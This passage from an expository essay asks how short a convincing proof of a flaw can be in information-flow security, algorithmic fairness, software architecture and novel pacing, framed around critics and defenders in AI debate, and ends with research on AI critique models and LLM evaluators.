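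$$M(h,\ell)=M(h',\ell)\quad\text{for all } h,\,h' \text{ and } \ell.$$

Some requirements apply to each run separately, such as a rule that a program must not write to the network after reading a file. But under non-interference, whether one run is acceptable depends on the program's other runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a requirement on a program's whole set of runs. A hyperproperty is *k-safety* if every program that violates it has a witness of at most *k* finite traces, with runs taking the place of parts.

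Suppose a login program compares the stored password with an outsider's guess, 01. It answers "yes" if the password is 01 and "no" if it is 10. Each run looks normal alone, but together they prove that the output depends on the secret, so they are a complete witness of size two. Non-interference is therefore a 2-safety property, and one run is never enough to refute it. The judge can check the two runs by repeating them, or can use *self-composition*, in which a combined program runs two copies of the original and raises an alarm if their outputs differ.

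Other leaks take more runs to prove. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into *k* shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and can output a share when it runs. If each run outputs only one share, a critic needs *k* runs to prove that the system leaks the whole secret.

### Programs that make random choices

Two runs with different outputs prove a leak only if the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that arbitrarily chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. A critic might show one run in which the secret and the output are both 0, and another in which both are 1. The defender can answer with a third run, in which the secret is 0 and the output is 1.

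*Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) discusses *generalized non-interference*, a requirement that suits such programs. For any two runs, there must be a third that combines the public inputs and outputs of one with the secret inputs of the other. This is not a *k*-safety property for any *k*, because the third run could always be among those the critic has not shown. If the critic claims that no such run exists for some pair, the defender can give a short disproof by showing one, just as a defender can quote a passage that a critic says is missing from a novel.

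Generalized non-interference depends only on which outputs are possible, not on how likely they are. If the program in the example makes each of its three choices with equal probability, it outputs 1 with probability 2/3 when the secret is 1 and 1/3 when the secret is 0. An outsider who can run it repeatedly will soon learn the secret.

### Measuring a leak

Every useful login program violates non-interference, because even a "no" rules out one password. The practical question is how much the program leaks. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) compares two programs whose secret is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. One checks whether the secret is 01, and the other prints it.

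*Shannon entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely secrets give log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. The password check answers "yes" a quarter of the time, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise three secrets remain, with log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The leak is the average reduction in uncertainty:

$$\log_2 4-\tfrac34\log_2 3\approx 0.81\ \text{bits}.$$

The program that prints the secret leaks all 2 bits. Other measures also rank it as worse, but they give different numbers.

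| Measure | What it measures | Password check | Printing the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | average reduction in uncertainty | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |
| Min-entropy | growth in the chance of guessing the secret in one try | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Guessing entropy | average number of guesses saved | 0.75 guesses | 1.5 guesses |
| Channel capacity | largest Shannon leak for any probabilities of the secrets | 1 bit | 2 bits |

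For example, an outsider's chance of guessing the secret in one try starts at one in four. The password check raises it to one in two, and each doubling counts as one bit of min-entropy.

### How many runs prove a large leak

Yasuoka and Terauchi study the *bounding problem*: given a deterministic program and a number *q*, is the leak at most *q*? They prove that this is not a *k*-safety property for any *k*, under any of the four measures.

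Channel capacity shows why. It equals the logarithm of the number of different outputs that the secrets can produce, for whichever public input allows the most. To prove that it exceeds *q* bits, a critic has to show

$$\lfloor 2^{q}\rfloor+1$$

runs with the same public input and different outputs. (The brackets mean rounding down.) That is three runs for a bound of 1 bit, 1,025 for 10 bits, and 1,048,577 for 20 bits. Since *q* can be any number, no fixed *k* is always enough. If both sides fix *q* in advance, the witness size is fixed too, and the witness is short in the strict sense. In practice, a judge could still struggle with 1,025 runs.

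Fixing the bound does not help when the leak is measured by Shannon entropy. Suppose we take the program that prints one of four secrets and add 9,996 secrets for which it always prints 00. The original four runs are unchanged, but if all 10,000 secrets are equally likely, the leak falls from 2 bits to about 0.004. Whatever runs a critic shows, we can keep them and make the leak as small as we like by adding enough such secrets, so the runs prove almost nothing about the average leak.

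If the judge knows how many secrets there are, this dilution is limited. Suppose a program prints its secret, all secrets are equally likely, and the critic wants to prove a leak of more than 1 bit. The judge must allow that every secret not yet shown might produce the same output as one already shown. The critic then needs the following numbers of runs.

| Possible secrets | Runs needed, channel capacity | Runs needed, Shannon entropy |
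|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 3 | 92 |
| 1,048,576 | 3 | about 49,000 |

Min-entropy behaves like channel capacity if the program has no public input. With public inputs, it also loses its short witness, because the standard definition averages over them, and a program might reveal the whole secret for one public input and nothing for a million others. Channel capacity keeps its short witness because it is a maximum over public inputs, so it depends only on the worst one.

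### Majority counting

Yasuoka and Terauchi find a matching gap in computational difficulty. They consider *loop-free boolean programs*, which use only true-or-false variables, assignments and if-statements. For these programs, checking non-interference is coNP-complete, meaning it is in coNP and at least as hard as every other problem there. If a program violates non-interference, two runs are enough to prove it quickly.

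The bounding problem is PP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class PP. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) defines PP using a machine that can branch into many possible computations and answers "yes" if more than half of them answer "yes". A typical problem in PP is to decide whether more than half of the possible settings of a logical formula's variables make it true. For a formula with 100 variables, a proof that lists the settings that make it true would need more than 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> of them.

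The connection with leaks is clearest in a program that reads 100 secret true-or-false values and outputs whether they satisfy a formula. To prove that the program leaks, it is enough to give one setting of the values that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't. The size of the Shannon leak depends on the share of all settings that satisfy the formula. It is 1 bit if half do, 0.81 bits if a quarter do, and about 0.01 bits if one in a thousand does.

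PP contains both NP and coNP, and most researchers believe it is larger than either. If we fix the bound and the program has no public input, the min-entropy and guessing-entropy versions become easier. Deciding whether the leak exceeds the bound is then NP-complete, and deciding whether it stays within the bound is coNP-complete. Yasuoka and Terauchi's 2012 paper lists the complexity of the Shannon version as unknown.

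If the judge can read code, the single line that prints the secret may be enough to prove a leak of 2 bits, without any runs of the program. But unless PP equals NP, not every leak above a given bound has a proof of manageable length that is quick to check. Debates with many turns could still settle such questions in principle, since PSPACE contains PP.

### Whether it happens and how much

The same contrast appears outside security. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a requirement that a system's mean response time, over all its runs, be at most one second. No finite set of slow runs can prove that a system violates this requirement, because the system might have enough fast runs to bring the mean down. If the requirement were instead that every response take at most one second, a single slower response would prove a violation. Replacing the average with a maximum makes a flaw easier to prove,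 but it also changes what counts as a flaw. A system with one slow response in a million would fail the second requirement but could easily meet the first.

### Unequal treatment by a decision system

Systems that decide who gets a loan or a job can be unfair in both ways. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require a system to treat similar people similarly. Let *M*(*x*) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person *x*, let *D* measure the difference between two sets of probabilities, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how different two people are for the task at hand. The requirement is

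$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)\quad\text{for every pair } x,\,y.$$

If two applicants differ by 0.1, but one has a 90% chance of approval and the other has a 40% chance, their treatment differs by 0.5. The pair is then a witness of size two, regardless of how the system treats everyone else.

The judge also needs to accept the measure of similarity. Otherwise, the defender can reply that the two applicants were not alike. The measure is a hidden part of the witness, like a reader's background beliefs about a novel. Dwork and colleagues suggest that it should be public, and that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They admit that finding a suitable measure is among the hardest parts of their approach.

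Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, use a simpler test. Their "unfairness witness" is a pair of applicants who are identical except for a protected attribute, such as race or gender, and receive different decisions. They look for one by self-composition, joining two copies of a neural network and searching for an input on which the copies disagree. An exhaustive search could also prove that no such pair exists, but the network often has too many paths for this to be practical.

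A gap between group averages is harder to prove. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, point out how difficult it might be to explain why a program accepts 40% of minority applicants and 70% of the others. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, and the rules allow a gap of at most 20 percentage points. The critic can show approvals from the majority and rejections from the minority. The judge must allow for the possibility that the system rejected all the other majority applicants and approved all the other minority applicants. If the critic shows *a* approvals and *b* rejections, the gap is certain to be at least

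$$\frac{a}{1000}-\frac{1000-b}{1000}=\frac{a+b-1000}{1000}.$$

For this to exceed 0.2, the critic has to show at least 1,201 of the 2,000 decisions. With ten times as many applicants, the critic would have to show about ten times as many decisions.

A judge who will accept an estimate that is probably close can check far fewer people. A random sample of 400 people from each group would usually give an estimate within about seven percentage points of the true gap, even if each group had a million members. It doesn't matter who chooses a witness, but the critic must not choose this sample, because it could pick 400 rejected minority applicants and 400 approved majority applicants from almost any large system.

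The critic can still help by saying which groups to compare. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) considers systems that might be unfair to a subgroup defined by several attributes together. A moderate sample is enough to estimate the rates for a very large number of subgroups, but finding one with an unfair rate is computationally hard in the worst case. Once the critic names a subgroup, the judge can draw a fresh sample from it.

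A critic with access to the program can also cover many applicants with one piece of evidence. FairSquare, a tool by Albarghouthi and colleagues, describes sets of applicants by ranges of their attributes, such as every applicant from a top-five college with three to ten years' experience. It uses a model of the population to calculate how common each set is, then adds up the results until they prove or disprove a gap. Someone else can check the list of sets without examining individual applicants, though the list may be long for a complicated program.

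Searching for unequal pairs will not necessarily reveal a gap between groups. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which a protected group makes up 10% of the people, and the measure of similarity divides everyone by something like credit score. For 10,000 people, their example gives these numbers:

| | Lower scores, worse loan offer | Higher scores, better loan offer |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 900 | 100 |
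| Everyone else | 900 | 8,100 |

People with similar scores always see the same offer, so there is no unequal pair. Yet 10% of the protected group see the better offer, compared with 90% of everyone else. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap their requirement permits equals the *earthmover distance* between the groups, which is the smallest average distance we would have to move one group's members to make its distribution match the other's. Here we would have to move 80% of the protected group from lower to higher scores, a distance of about 1, so the largest gap is about 80 percentage points. A defender could argue that such a gap is fair because it reflects ability to repay. Conversely, a system can give both groups equal averages while deliberately choosing unqualified members of the protected group.

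Some measures of amount still have fairly small witnesses. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) takes one applicant, varies only the protected attributes, and counts how many clearly different outcomes the system produces. Like channel capacity, this is a maximum based on counting different outputs, so a critic can prove there are at least ten outcomes by showing ten versions of the applicant. On one census-based benchmark with 90 combinations of protected attributes, the search found 2,245 cases of unequal treatment, but on average only about four of them reached the maximum of 19 outcomes. Proving that no applicant has more than *k* outcomes requires comparing *k* + 1 copies of the network, which soon takes too much computation.

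## A codebase whose dependencies are tangled

One module *depends* on another if it uses the other's code, usually by importing it. Modules that depend on each other, directly or through other modules, form a *dependency cycle*. Programmers try to avoid cycles, which make it hard to test, change or reuse one module without the others. A critic can prove that a cycle exists by showing the import statements that form it, one for each module in the cycle. If Orders imports Billing and Billing imports Orders, those two lines prove the cycle, whatever the rest of the codebase contains.

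Calling the whole architecture tangled is a claim about degree. As with leaks, proving that something happens can be much easier than proving how much of it there is. A large codebase can contain a few cycles and still be easy to work on, so the two sides need a measure of how tangled it is, and they may disagree on which to use.

### Four architectural smells

*Architectural smells* are patterns in a program's structure that tend to make it harder to change. The tool Arcan draws a graph of a program's components and their dependencies, then searches it for four smells. One of its tests uses a component's *instability*, the share of its dependencies that are outgoing:

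$$I=\frac{\text{outgoing}}{\text{incoming}+\text{outgoing}}.$$

A component has a low score and counts as stable if many others use it and it uses few others. *On the evolution and impact of Architectural Smells* (Sas, Avgeriou and Uyumaz, 2022) describes the four tests.

| Smell | Arcan's test | What the critic has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic dependency | Components depend on each other in a loop | The dependencies in the loop |
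| Unstable dependency | A component depends on many components less stable than itself (the threshold is 30% of its dependencies) | Its dependencies, and everything that depends on them |
| Hub-like dependency | Incoming and outgoing dependencies both exceed the system's median, and differ by less than a quarter of their total | All of the component's dependencies, and the counts for other components |
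| God component | A component has far more lines of code than the others | Its size and theirs |

Only the cycle can be shown with evidence that holds whatever the rest of the codebase contains. Suppose a critic says that Reports depends on a less stable component, Charts. Reports has 4 outgoing and 12 incoming dependencies, so its instability is 0.25. Charts has 3 outgoing dependencies and, as far as the critic has shown, 1 incoming, so its instability is 0.75. If eight more components use Charts, its instability falls to 0.25, the same as that of Reports, and the critic's claim is false. The claim therefore assumes that those eight imports don't exist, and the defender can refute it by showing them.

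Under the test for hubs, a component with 30 outgoing dependencies can count as a hub only if it has between 19 and 49 incoming ones. The defender could therefore rebut the claim that it is a hub by showing that 50 components depend on it, although this hardly makes it less central.

An older definition of a god component set a fixed limit on lines of code, so an oversized component was enough evidence by itself. Arcan's limit depends on the sizes of the other components, so the same component could fall within the limit in a system whose other components are larger.

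A program can compute these counts, so the judge can check them without reading the whole codebase. But the counts alone don't show whether the codebase is tangled.

### How many dependencies have to go

One exact measure of the tangle is the smallest number of dependencies we would have to remove to put the modules in an order where each depends only on earlier ones. Such an order exists exactly when there are no cycles. Mathematicians call a smallest set of dependencies to remove a *minimum feedback arc set*.

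Consider four modules with six dependencies:

- Accounts depends on Billing and Delivery.
- Billing depends on Accounts and Catalogue.
- Catalogue depends on Delivery.
- Delivery depends on Billing.

Accounts and Billing form one loop, and Billing, Catalogue and Delivery form another. These two loops share no dependency, so breaking both takes at least two removals. Two are enough, because if Billing stops depending on Accounts and Delivery stops depending on Billing, the order Delivery, Catalogue, Billing, Accounts works. A different pair of removals could break both loops but leave a third, in which Accounts depends on Delivery, Delivery on Billing, and Billing on Accounts.

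The two proofs give the same number in this example, but they don't always. Suppose a shop's software has three services, Orders, Payments and Stock, each with a public module and an internal one. Each public module depends on its own internal module, and each internal module depends on the public modules of the other two services. Every loop then uses the link from public to internal module in at least two services. There are only three such links, so any two loops share at least one, and counting separate loops can prove only that at least one dependency must be removed. Removing one is never enough, because two of the services will still depend on each other. Removing two of the three links breaks every loop, so the minimum is two.

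The critic can prove this better by showing three loops, one for each pair of services, and pointing out that no dependency belongs to more than two of them. Removing one dependency therefore cannot break all three loops.

No known argument of this kind works for every codebase. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, and deciding whether a given number of removals is enough is NP-complete. If, whenever a number is not enough, there were a proof of this that could be checked in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP.

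Even when a proof exists, it can be long. We can always break every loop by removing at most half of the dependencies. To do this, we put the modules in any order and remove either the dependencies that point forwards or those that point backwards, whichever group is smaller. The same is true of any set of dependencies a critic shows. If it shows 1,001, removing 500 is enough to break every loop they form, so a proof that more than 500 must be removed needs at least 1,002. In a codebase with 10,000 dependencies, 500 is 5%. If the two sides agree that "tangled" means that more than 5% must be removed, the length of the proof grows in proportion to the codebase.

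A debate can avoid showing so many dependencies by asking the defender to commit to an order for the modules and a list of at most 500 exceptions. The critic wins by finding one dependency that points the wrong way and isn't on the list, and the judge only has to check that dependency. The weakness is that the defender might fail to find a good enough order even though one exists.

### A study of 151 Java repositories

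One study shows how the choice of measure can affect the conclusion. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) asked whether coding agents, AI tools that can edit many files on their own, damage the architecture of existing software. They studied 151 open-source Java repositories, 74 of which had started using agents. They identified those 74 from configuration files for tools such as Claude Code, or from notes in the change history naming an AI tool as co-author. The other 77 were similar projects with no such signs when they were chosen.

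Larsen and Moghaddam followed each repository for 13 months, from six months before adoption to six months after, and ran Arcan on monthly snapshots. They used the same calendar periods for the projects without agents. They then estimated how each adopting project would have developed without agents and compared that estimate with what happened. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if agents had no effect.

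| Measure | Estimated effect of adoption | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Total smells | +1.1% | 0.82 |
| Lines of code | +12.8% | 0.003 |
| Smells per thousand lines | −6.7% | 0.004 |
| Packages | +9.7% | 0.032 |
| Smells per package | −3.1% | 0.064 |
| Unstable dependencies | +5.8% | 0.032 |

The density of smells fell because the amount of code grew while the number of smells barely changed. The first two rows imply a fall of about 10%. The main analysis gives 6.7%, partly because it added 1 to each value before taking logarithms. Without this step, the fall is 13.0%. The result for unstable dependencies is weak, because its *p*-value rises to 0.128 after a correction for testing four smells at once.

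### Opposite verdicts from true figures

Suppose two AI systems debate whether agents made these codebases more tangled. The defender says smell density fell by 6.7%, a statistically significant improvement. The critic says the projects have no fewer smells than they would have had without agents, and that unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%. The study reports all of these results, so checking them against it would not help a judge who heard only one side's. The judge could reach either verdict, depending on which side that was.

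Larsen and Moghaddam warn that the density figure alone would invite the misleading headline "AI tools improve architecture". They conclude there is no evidence of damage over six months, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in total smells runs from about −8% to +11%, so a moderate increase is still possible. The fall in density is also less certain than it appears from the *p*-value. The study lost 29 of its original 180 repositories, many of them large projects that Arcan could not analyse. Under the most pessimistic assumption about these, the fall shrinks to 2.3%, which could be due to chance.

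The right measure depends on what the judge wants to know. A team that plans to fix every smell should look at the total, but density might be more useful to a programmer who wants to know how often they will run into one in everyday work. If the two sides don't agree on a measure before the debate, each can choose the one that favors its case.

The repositories had an average of 333 cyclic dependencies, but fewer than ten of each of the other smells. A critic could probably find a cycle in most of them, with or without agents, so one cycle gives the judge little evidence that a project is worse than usual.

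The number of cycles can also be a poor guide to the work needed to remove them. All 333 might pass through one dependency, and removing it would then break them all. Ten modules that all depend on one another contain 1,112,073 cycles, but removing 45 of their 90 dependencies is enough to break every cycle.

### Do the measures match developers' judgments?

Tools disagree about which files are most complex, as well as about whether to divide by size. In *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools*, Lefever, Cai and colleagues (2021) ran six tools on 14,795 files from ten Java projects. Two of the tools shared, on average, only 13.5 of the 20 files that each ranked as most complex.

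Tools define cycles differently, even though cycles seem easier to agree on. DV8 reports a package cycle when two folders depend on each other, while Structure101 looks for any group of packages connected by loops. If A depends on B, B on C, and C on A, Structure101 finds a tangle, but there is no package cycle by DV8's definition. The critic and the defender could each run a respected tool on the same code and get different answers. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026) reports that metrics for the same quality of individual classes also often conflict.

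For single files, some measures agree well with experts. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) compared several measures with human ratings of how easy Java files are to maintain. Each measure's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hard-to-maintain file as worse than a randomly chosen easy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning model | 0.97 |
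| CodeScene's Code Health | 0.95 |
| Microsoft's Maintainability Index | 0.89 |
| SonarQube's estimated repair time | 0.86 |
| Average human expert | 0.83 |
| SonarQube's debt ratio | 0.60 |

SonarQube's debt ratio divides the repair time by the estimated time needed to write the code. The two SonarQube scores are another case where dividing by size makes a large difference, this time for the worse.

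A file can be easy to read and still belong to a tangled system, so these results don't validate measures of architecture, for which there is less evidence. Sas and colleagues analysed nine projects at ASML, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, and showed the results to 12 of the engineers and architects who worked on them. Most said the results matched their expectations, although some had underestimated the number of cycles. One described changing a component that had two of the smells. The change spread to 56 other components and took five or six teams a year to finish.

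These interviews suggest that Arcan finds places that cause real trouble. But the engineers had seen the report before they commented, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The study also did not measure how many of the reported smells were harmless. Some engineers said that a hub can be deliberate, because it gives other components a single, simpler way to reach low-level functions.

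Records of past work offer a check that doesn't depend on opinions. Lefever and colleagues compared the tools' measures with how often programmers had changed each file and fixed bugs in it. Apart from size and complexity, measures based only on the code did not correlate even moderately with these records. Measures that also used the project's history, such as which files tend to change together, did better. A critic who wants to show that tangled dependencies create extra work may therefore make a stronger case with past changes that spread across many modules than with the dependency graph.

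Most research still relies on the graph or similar structural evidence. In *Architectural Degradation*, a review of 284 studies, Ahmad, Su and colleagues (2026) counted 357 metrics and found that structural ones were by far the most common. They caution that a change in such a metric doesn't necessarily mean the software has become harder to maintain.

### Erosion and the intended design

*Architectural erosion* occurs when a codebase gradually diverges from its intended design. A smell alone cannot prove erosion, because the team may have intended it. Larsen and Moghaddam use smell density only as a stand-in for erosion, since the intended designs of open-source projects are not available on a large scale.

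If the team has written down its design, the critic's evidence can be very short. For example, one project has a rule that code in its "core" folder must not import from its "adapters" folder. The critic can show that the code breaks this rule by citing the rule and a single forbidden import, just as it could cite an interface specification and an output in the wrong unit to show that the output violates the specification.

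Few projects have written rules about dependencies that a program could check. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) searched the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 3,346 projects, and found only 184 such rules, in 115 of the projects. The paper also cites a study of 395 developers which found that architecture documentation was mostly incomplete, informal and outdated.

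The defender can sometimes answer by quoting the rule more carefully. Ghimire and Damian's program flagged 51 of the rules as already broken when they were written, but human reviewers confirmed only 33. In most of the false alarms, the program's version of the rule did not match the original sentence or left out an exception.

The defender can also reply that the rules in the 33 confirmed cases often described an architecture that the team wanted, rather than one it had and then lost. The forbidden imports were usually in older code, and nearly all of these rules stayed broken. To prove erosion, the critic has to show that the code moved away from the design, for example with a dated rule and a later change that added a forbidden import. In these projects, only 14 of 7,480 later changes to code that the rules covered broke a rule in a new place.

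## A novel that is badly paced

*Pacing* is the relation between the time that passes in a story and the time it takes to read about it. A writer can cover several years in a few paragraphs or stretch out the few seconds it takes a dropped glass to hit the floor, an example from *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026). Either pace can be right, depending on the story.

Suppose a critic says that a novel of 40 chapters is too slow, and shows the judge chapter 12, in which two sisters spend 30 pages clearing out their late mother's house. The chapter is slow, but it is not a witness, because we could make the book well paced by rewriting only the other 39 chapters. Chapter 11 might be a chase that leaves the reader in need of a rest, and chapter 13 might depend on a letter the sisters find in the attic. If three similar chapters came first instead, and the letter never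 mattered, readers might give up during the same 30 pages.

Measuring the chapter more precisely doesn't help. *Computational Properties of Fiction Writing and Collaborative Work* (2013) discusses a tool that plots a readability score for each chapter. An unusual score is worth pointing out to the writer, but according to the paper, the score alone is no reason to change the chapter.

### Three meanings of "badly paced"

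Whether a larger set of chapters can be a witness depends on what the critic means.

| The charge | What the critic can show | What the judge has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Too many chapters are slow | The slow chapters | The definition of "slow" and the permitted share |
| The slow chapters are in the wrong places | An outline of the book | That the outline is accurate, and which events deserve the most space |
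| Readers lose interest | Reports from readers | That those readers are typical, and that pacing is what bored them |

Suppose the two sides agree that a novel is badly paced if more than 40% of its chapters are slow. The witness then grows with the length of the book, as it does under the "most" rule. The critic has to show 17 slow chapters out of 40, or 33 out of 80, although a random sample would be enough for an estimate. The sides also need a test for slowness, such as covering less than a day of the story in more than 20 pages, but that test could count every chapter of a thriller set in one night as slow.

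The proportion of slow chapters in a novel also doesn't depend on their order. If we shuffled the chapters, it would stay the same, even if 16 slow ones now came in a row.

**Slow chapters in the wrong places.** Here the critic can show an outline like this one.

| Chapters | Events | Time covered | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Someone murders a banker, and the police arrest Nora | three days | 80 |
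| 7–26 | Nora's family waits at home | two weeks | 290 |
| 27–28 | The trial | five months | 14 |
| 29–40 | Nora appeals and goes free | one year | 150 |

The judge can see from the outline within a minute that the family's wait takes up 20 times as many pages as the trial. But the outline is short only because each line stands for whole chapters that the judge hasn't read. The line "Nora's family waits at home" implies that nothing important happens in those 290 pages, which is a claim that something is missing. The defender can refute it by quoting a passage from chapter 15 in which Nora's brother destroys the murder weapon. Even if the outline is accurate, the defender can reply that the novel is about the family and the trial is a minor event.

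There is some evidence that people can judge pacing from outlines. *Improving Pacing in Long-Form Story Planning* (2023) describes a system that expands the vaguest items of an outline first, so that all the items end up about equally detailed. People judged its outlines to have more consistent pacing than those of a comparison system over 60% of the time. The figure was over 57% for stories written from the outlines. Both figures are above the 50% expected by chance, so some of the difference between the outlines carried over into the stories. However, consistent pacing is not necessarily good pacing, because a novel should usually give a trial more space than a breakfast.

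The critic might report that many readers stopped at chapter 12. This doesn't show that chapter 12 is at fault, because they may have been losing patience since chapter 5. In *Modeling Story Expectations*, Fong, Gui and Yang (2024) asked 263 people to read the first two chapters of short stories, rate how exciting each chapter was and how exciting they expected the next to be, and then decide whether to read a third. For each extra point of expected excitement on a five-point scale, the share who read on was 7.5 percentage points higher. Once the analysis accounted for expectations, the excitement rating of the chapter they had just read barely predicted that decision, although it still predicted how interested they said they were.

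The study shows a correlation, and its stories were very short. But if readers' interest depends on what they expect to happen, a quiet chapter can hold them because of something set up anywhere earlier in the book. In that case, no chapter or set of chapters is enough to show that readers will lose interest. The judge could read the whole novel to check, but after hearing two debaters argue about chapter 12, the judge won't read the book as an ordinary reader would.

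### LongStoryEval

Even if a critic can't show bad pacing with a few chapters, an AI model that reads the whole book might recognise it. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) tests how well models predict readers' opinions of complete novels. Its benchmark, LongStoryEval, contains 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, averaging 121,000 tokens each. It includes each book's average Goodreads rating and about 340,000 reader reviews in total.

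Yang and Jin used 150 of the books to compare four ways of scoring a novel:

- The model reads the whole book in one pass.
- The model scores each chapter, with a summary of the earlier ones for context, and the scores are averaged.
- The model revises a running review and score after every chapter.
- The model scores a summary of the plot and characters, together with some excerpts.

The table gives the rank correlation between the models' scores and readers' ratings, multiplied by 100. A value of 100 means the scores and ratings put the books in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

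| Method | GPT-4o, overall score | GPT-4o, plot score | DeepSeek-V2.5, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 5.5 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Chapter averages | 15.2 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| Running updates | 10.9 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Summaries | 13.4 | 15.3 | 14.4 |

These correlations are low. A correlation of 15.2 means that GPT-4o puts two randomly chosen books in the same order as readers about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. For one pass, the figure is 53%, although this test used only the books short enough for the models to read at once. With 150 books, scores unrelated to the ratings would produce a correlation of more than 5.5 in either direction about a third of the time. The one-pass result is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, and the small difference between chapter averages and summaries may be due to chance.

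The best result came from NovelCritique, an 8-billion-parameter model that Yang and Jin trained on 176,000 reviews of the other 450 books. It works from summaries and scored 27.7, which corresponds to the right order about 64% of the time. Its input also includes each book's genre and premise, so it may partly have learned which kinds of book readers like.

None of these numbers measures how well a model judges pacing. The plot criterion covers pace along with twists, conflicts, coherence and the ending. Goodreads has no separate ratings for plot, so the plot scores are compared with readers' overall ratings. A model could judge pacing perfectly and still do badly on this test if readers rate slow books highly because they like the characters.

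Each method also loses information about pacing. A chapter average treats the chapters as interchangeable, and the model scores each one without having read the later chapters it prepares for. Running updates are closest to how people read, but Yang and Jin found that a model which rated the early chapters highly rarely revised its assessment when problems appeared later, so it could easily miss that a novel slows down in the middle. A summary can reduce a 3-page chapter and a 30-page chapter to one sentence each. GPT-4o's plot scores nevertheless predicted ratings about as well from summaries as from full chapters, which suggests that the scores depend little on the pace of the prose.

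Yang and Jin also print three models' reviews of the fantasy novel *Remedial Magic*, which readers rated 2.9 out of 5 on average. GPT-4o's review praised the novel's "well-paced storytelling", Llama 3.1-8B's described the pacing as uneven and sometimes rushed, and NovelCritique's described it as somewhat slow. None of the reviews cited a chapter as evidence for its assessment of the pacing, and all three gave the plot 3.5.

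### Newer results

Asking a model for specific scenes doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues had AI reviewers assess stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words on 14 tests of creative writing. For pacing, each reviewer had to list the scenes that stretch or compress time, argue that each works or doesn't, and give an overall score from 1 to 10. A critic in a debate might prepare its case the same way.

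Liu and colleagues dropped one of their three reviewers because 93% of its scores were 10. Across all 14 tests, agreement between the other two reviewers' scores was only 0.206, where 1 is full agreement. Yet another AI model checked a sample of their comments and rated 91% of one reviewer's and 83% of the other's as faithful to the story. The reviewers could describe the scenes accurately and still disagree in their judgment of the whole story.

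Some automatic methods appear to do much better. The scoring method in *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a correlation of 0.93 with human judgments, but this was for ranking ten AI systems by their average performance on short Chinese texts. Averages over many texts hide mistakes about single ones, and a debate about one novel requires a judgment of that particular novel. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that AI ratings rank story-writing systems well but agree only moderately or weakly with people about individual stories.

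Feng and colleagues' method divides a text's quality into weighted parts, such as logic, richness and paragraphing, but scores the reader's overall impression as a whole. Loss of interest is part of that impression, and AI models are poor at predicting such reactions. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared an AI judge's ratings of 100 human-written short stories with people's ratings. The rank correlation was 0.31 for how elaborate a story was, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

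### Recognising a flaw without stating it

A model acting as a critic might recognise that a text is flawed but be unable to say why, and would then have nothing to show the judge. OpenAI researchers looked for this gap between recognising and explaining flaws in an early study of AI critics, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They trained models to write short summaries, predict whether a summary had a flaw, and write a critique that pointed out the flaw.

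To compare the last two abilities, they had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. One way was to keep the answer that the model thought less likely to be flawed. The other was to have the model criticise both answers, ask people how serious each valid criticism was, and keep the answer with the less serious one. If *Q*<sub>D</sub> is the average quality of the answers chosen by the model's predictions, and *Q*<sub>C</sub> is the average quality of those chosen by its critiques, the gap is

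$$Q_D-Q_C.$$

A positive gap means that the model's predictions contain information about quality that its critiques don't convey. Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries, and it was about the same for small and large models. People discarded invalid critiques but didn't correct the predictions, which gave the critiques an advantage and makes the positive gap stronger evidence.

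The gap was negative for addition and for multiple-choice questions about a passage, but positive for a logic puzzle in which the model had to find a condition that a proposed solution breaks. One broken condition is enough to prove the solution wrong, so a model can fail to state a flaw even when the proof is as short as possible.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the model has noticed the actual flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a worker's writing style and predict a flaw because that worker often makes mistakes. An unexplained low score for a novel could also come from something other than its pacing. Tutone and colleagues' AI judge gave every AI-written story full marks for creativity, although people rated those stories about the same as the human-written ones.

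Later studies have found gaps in both directions:

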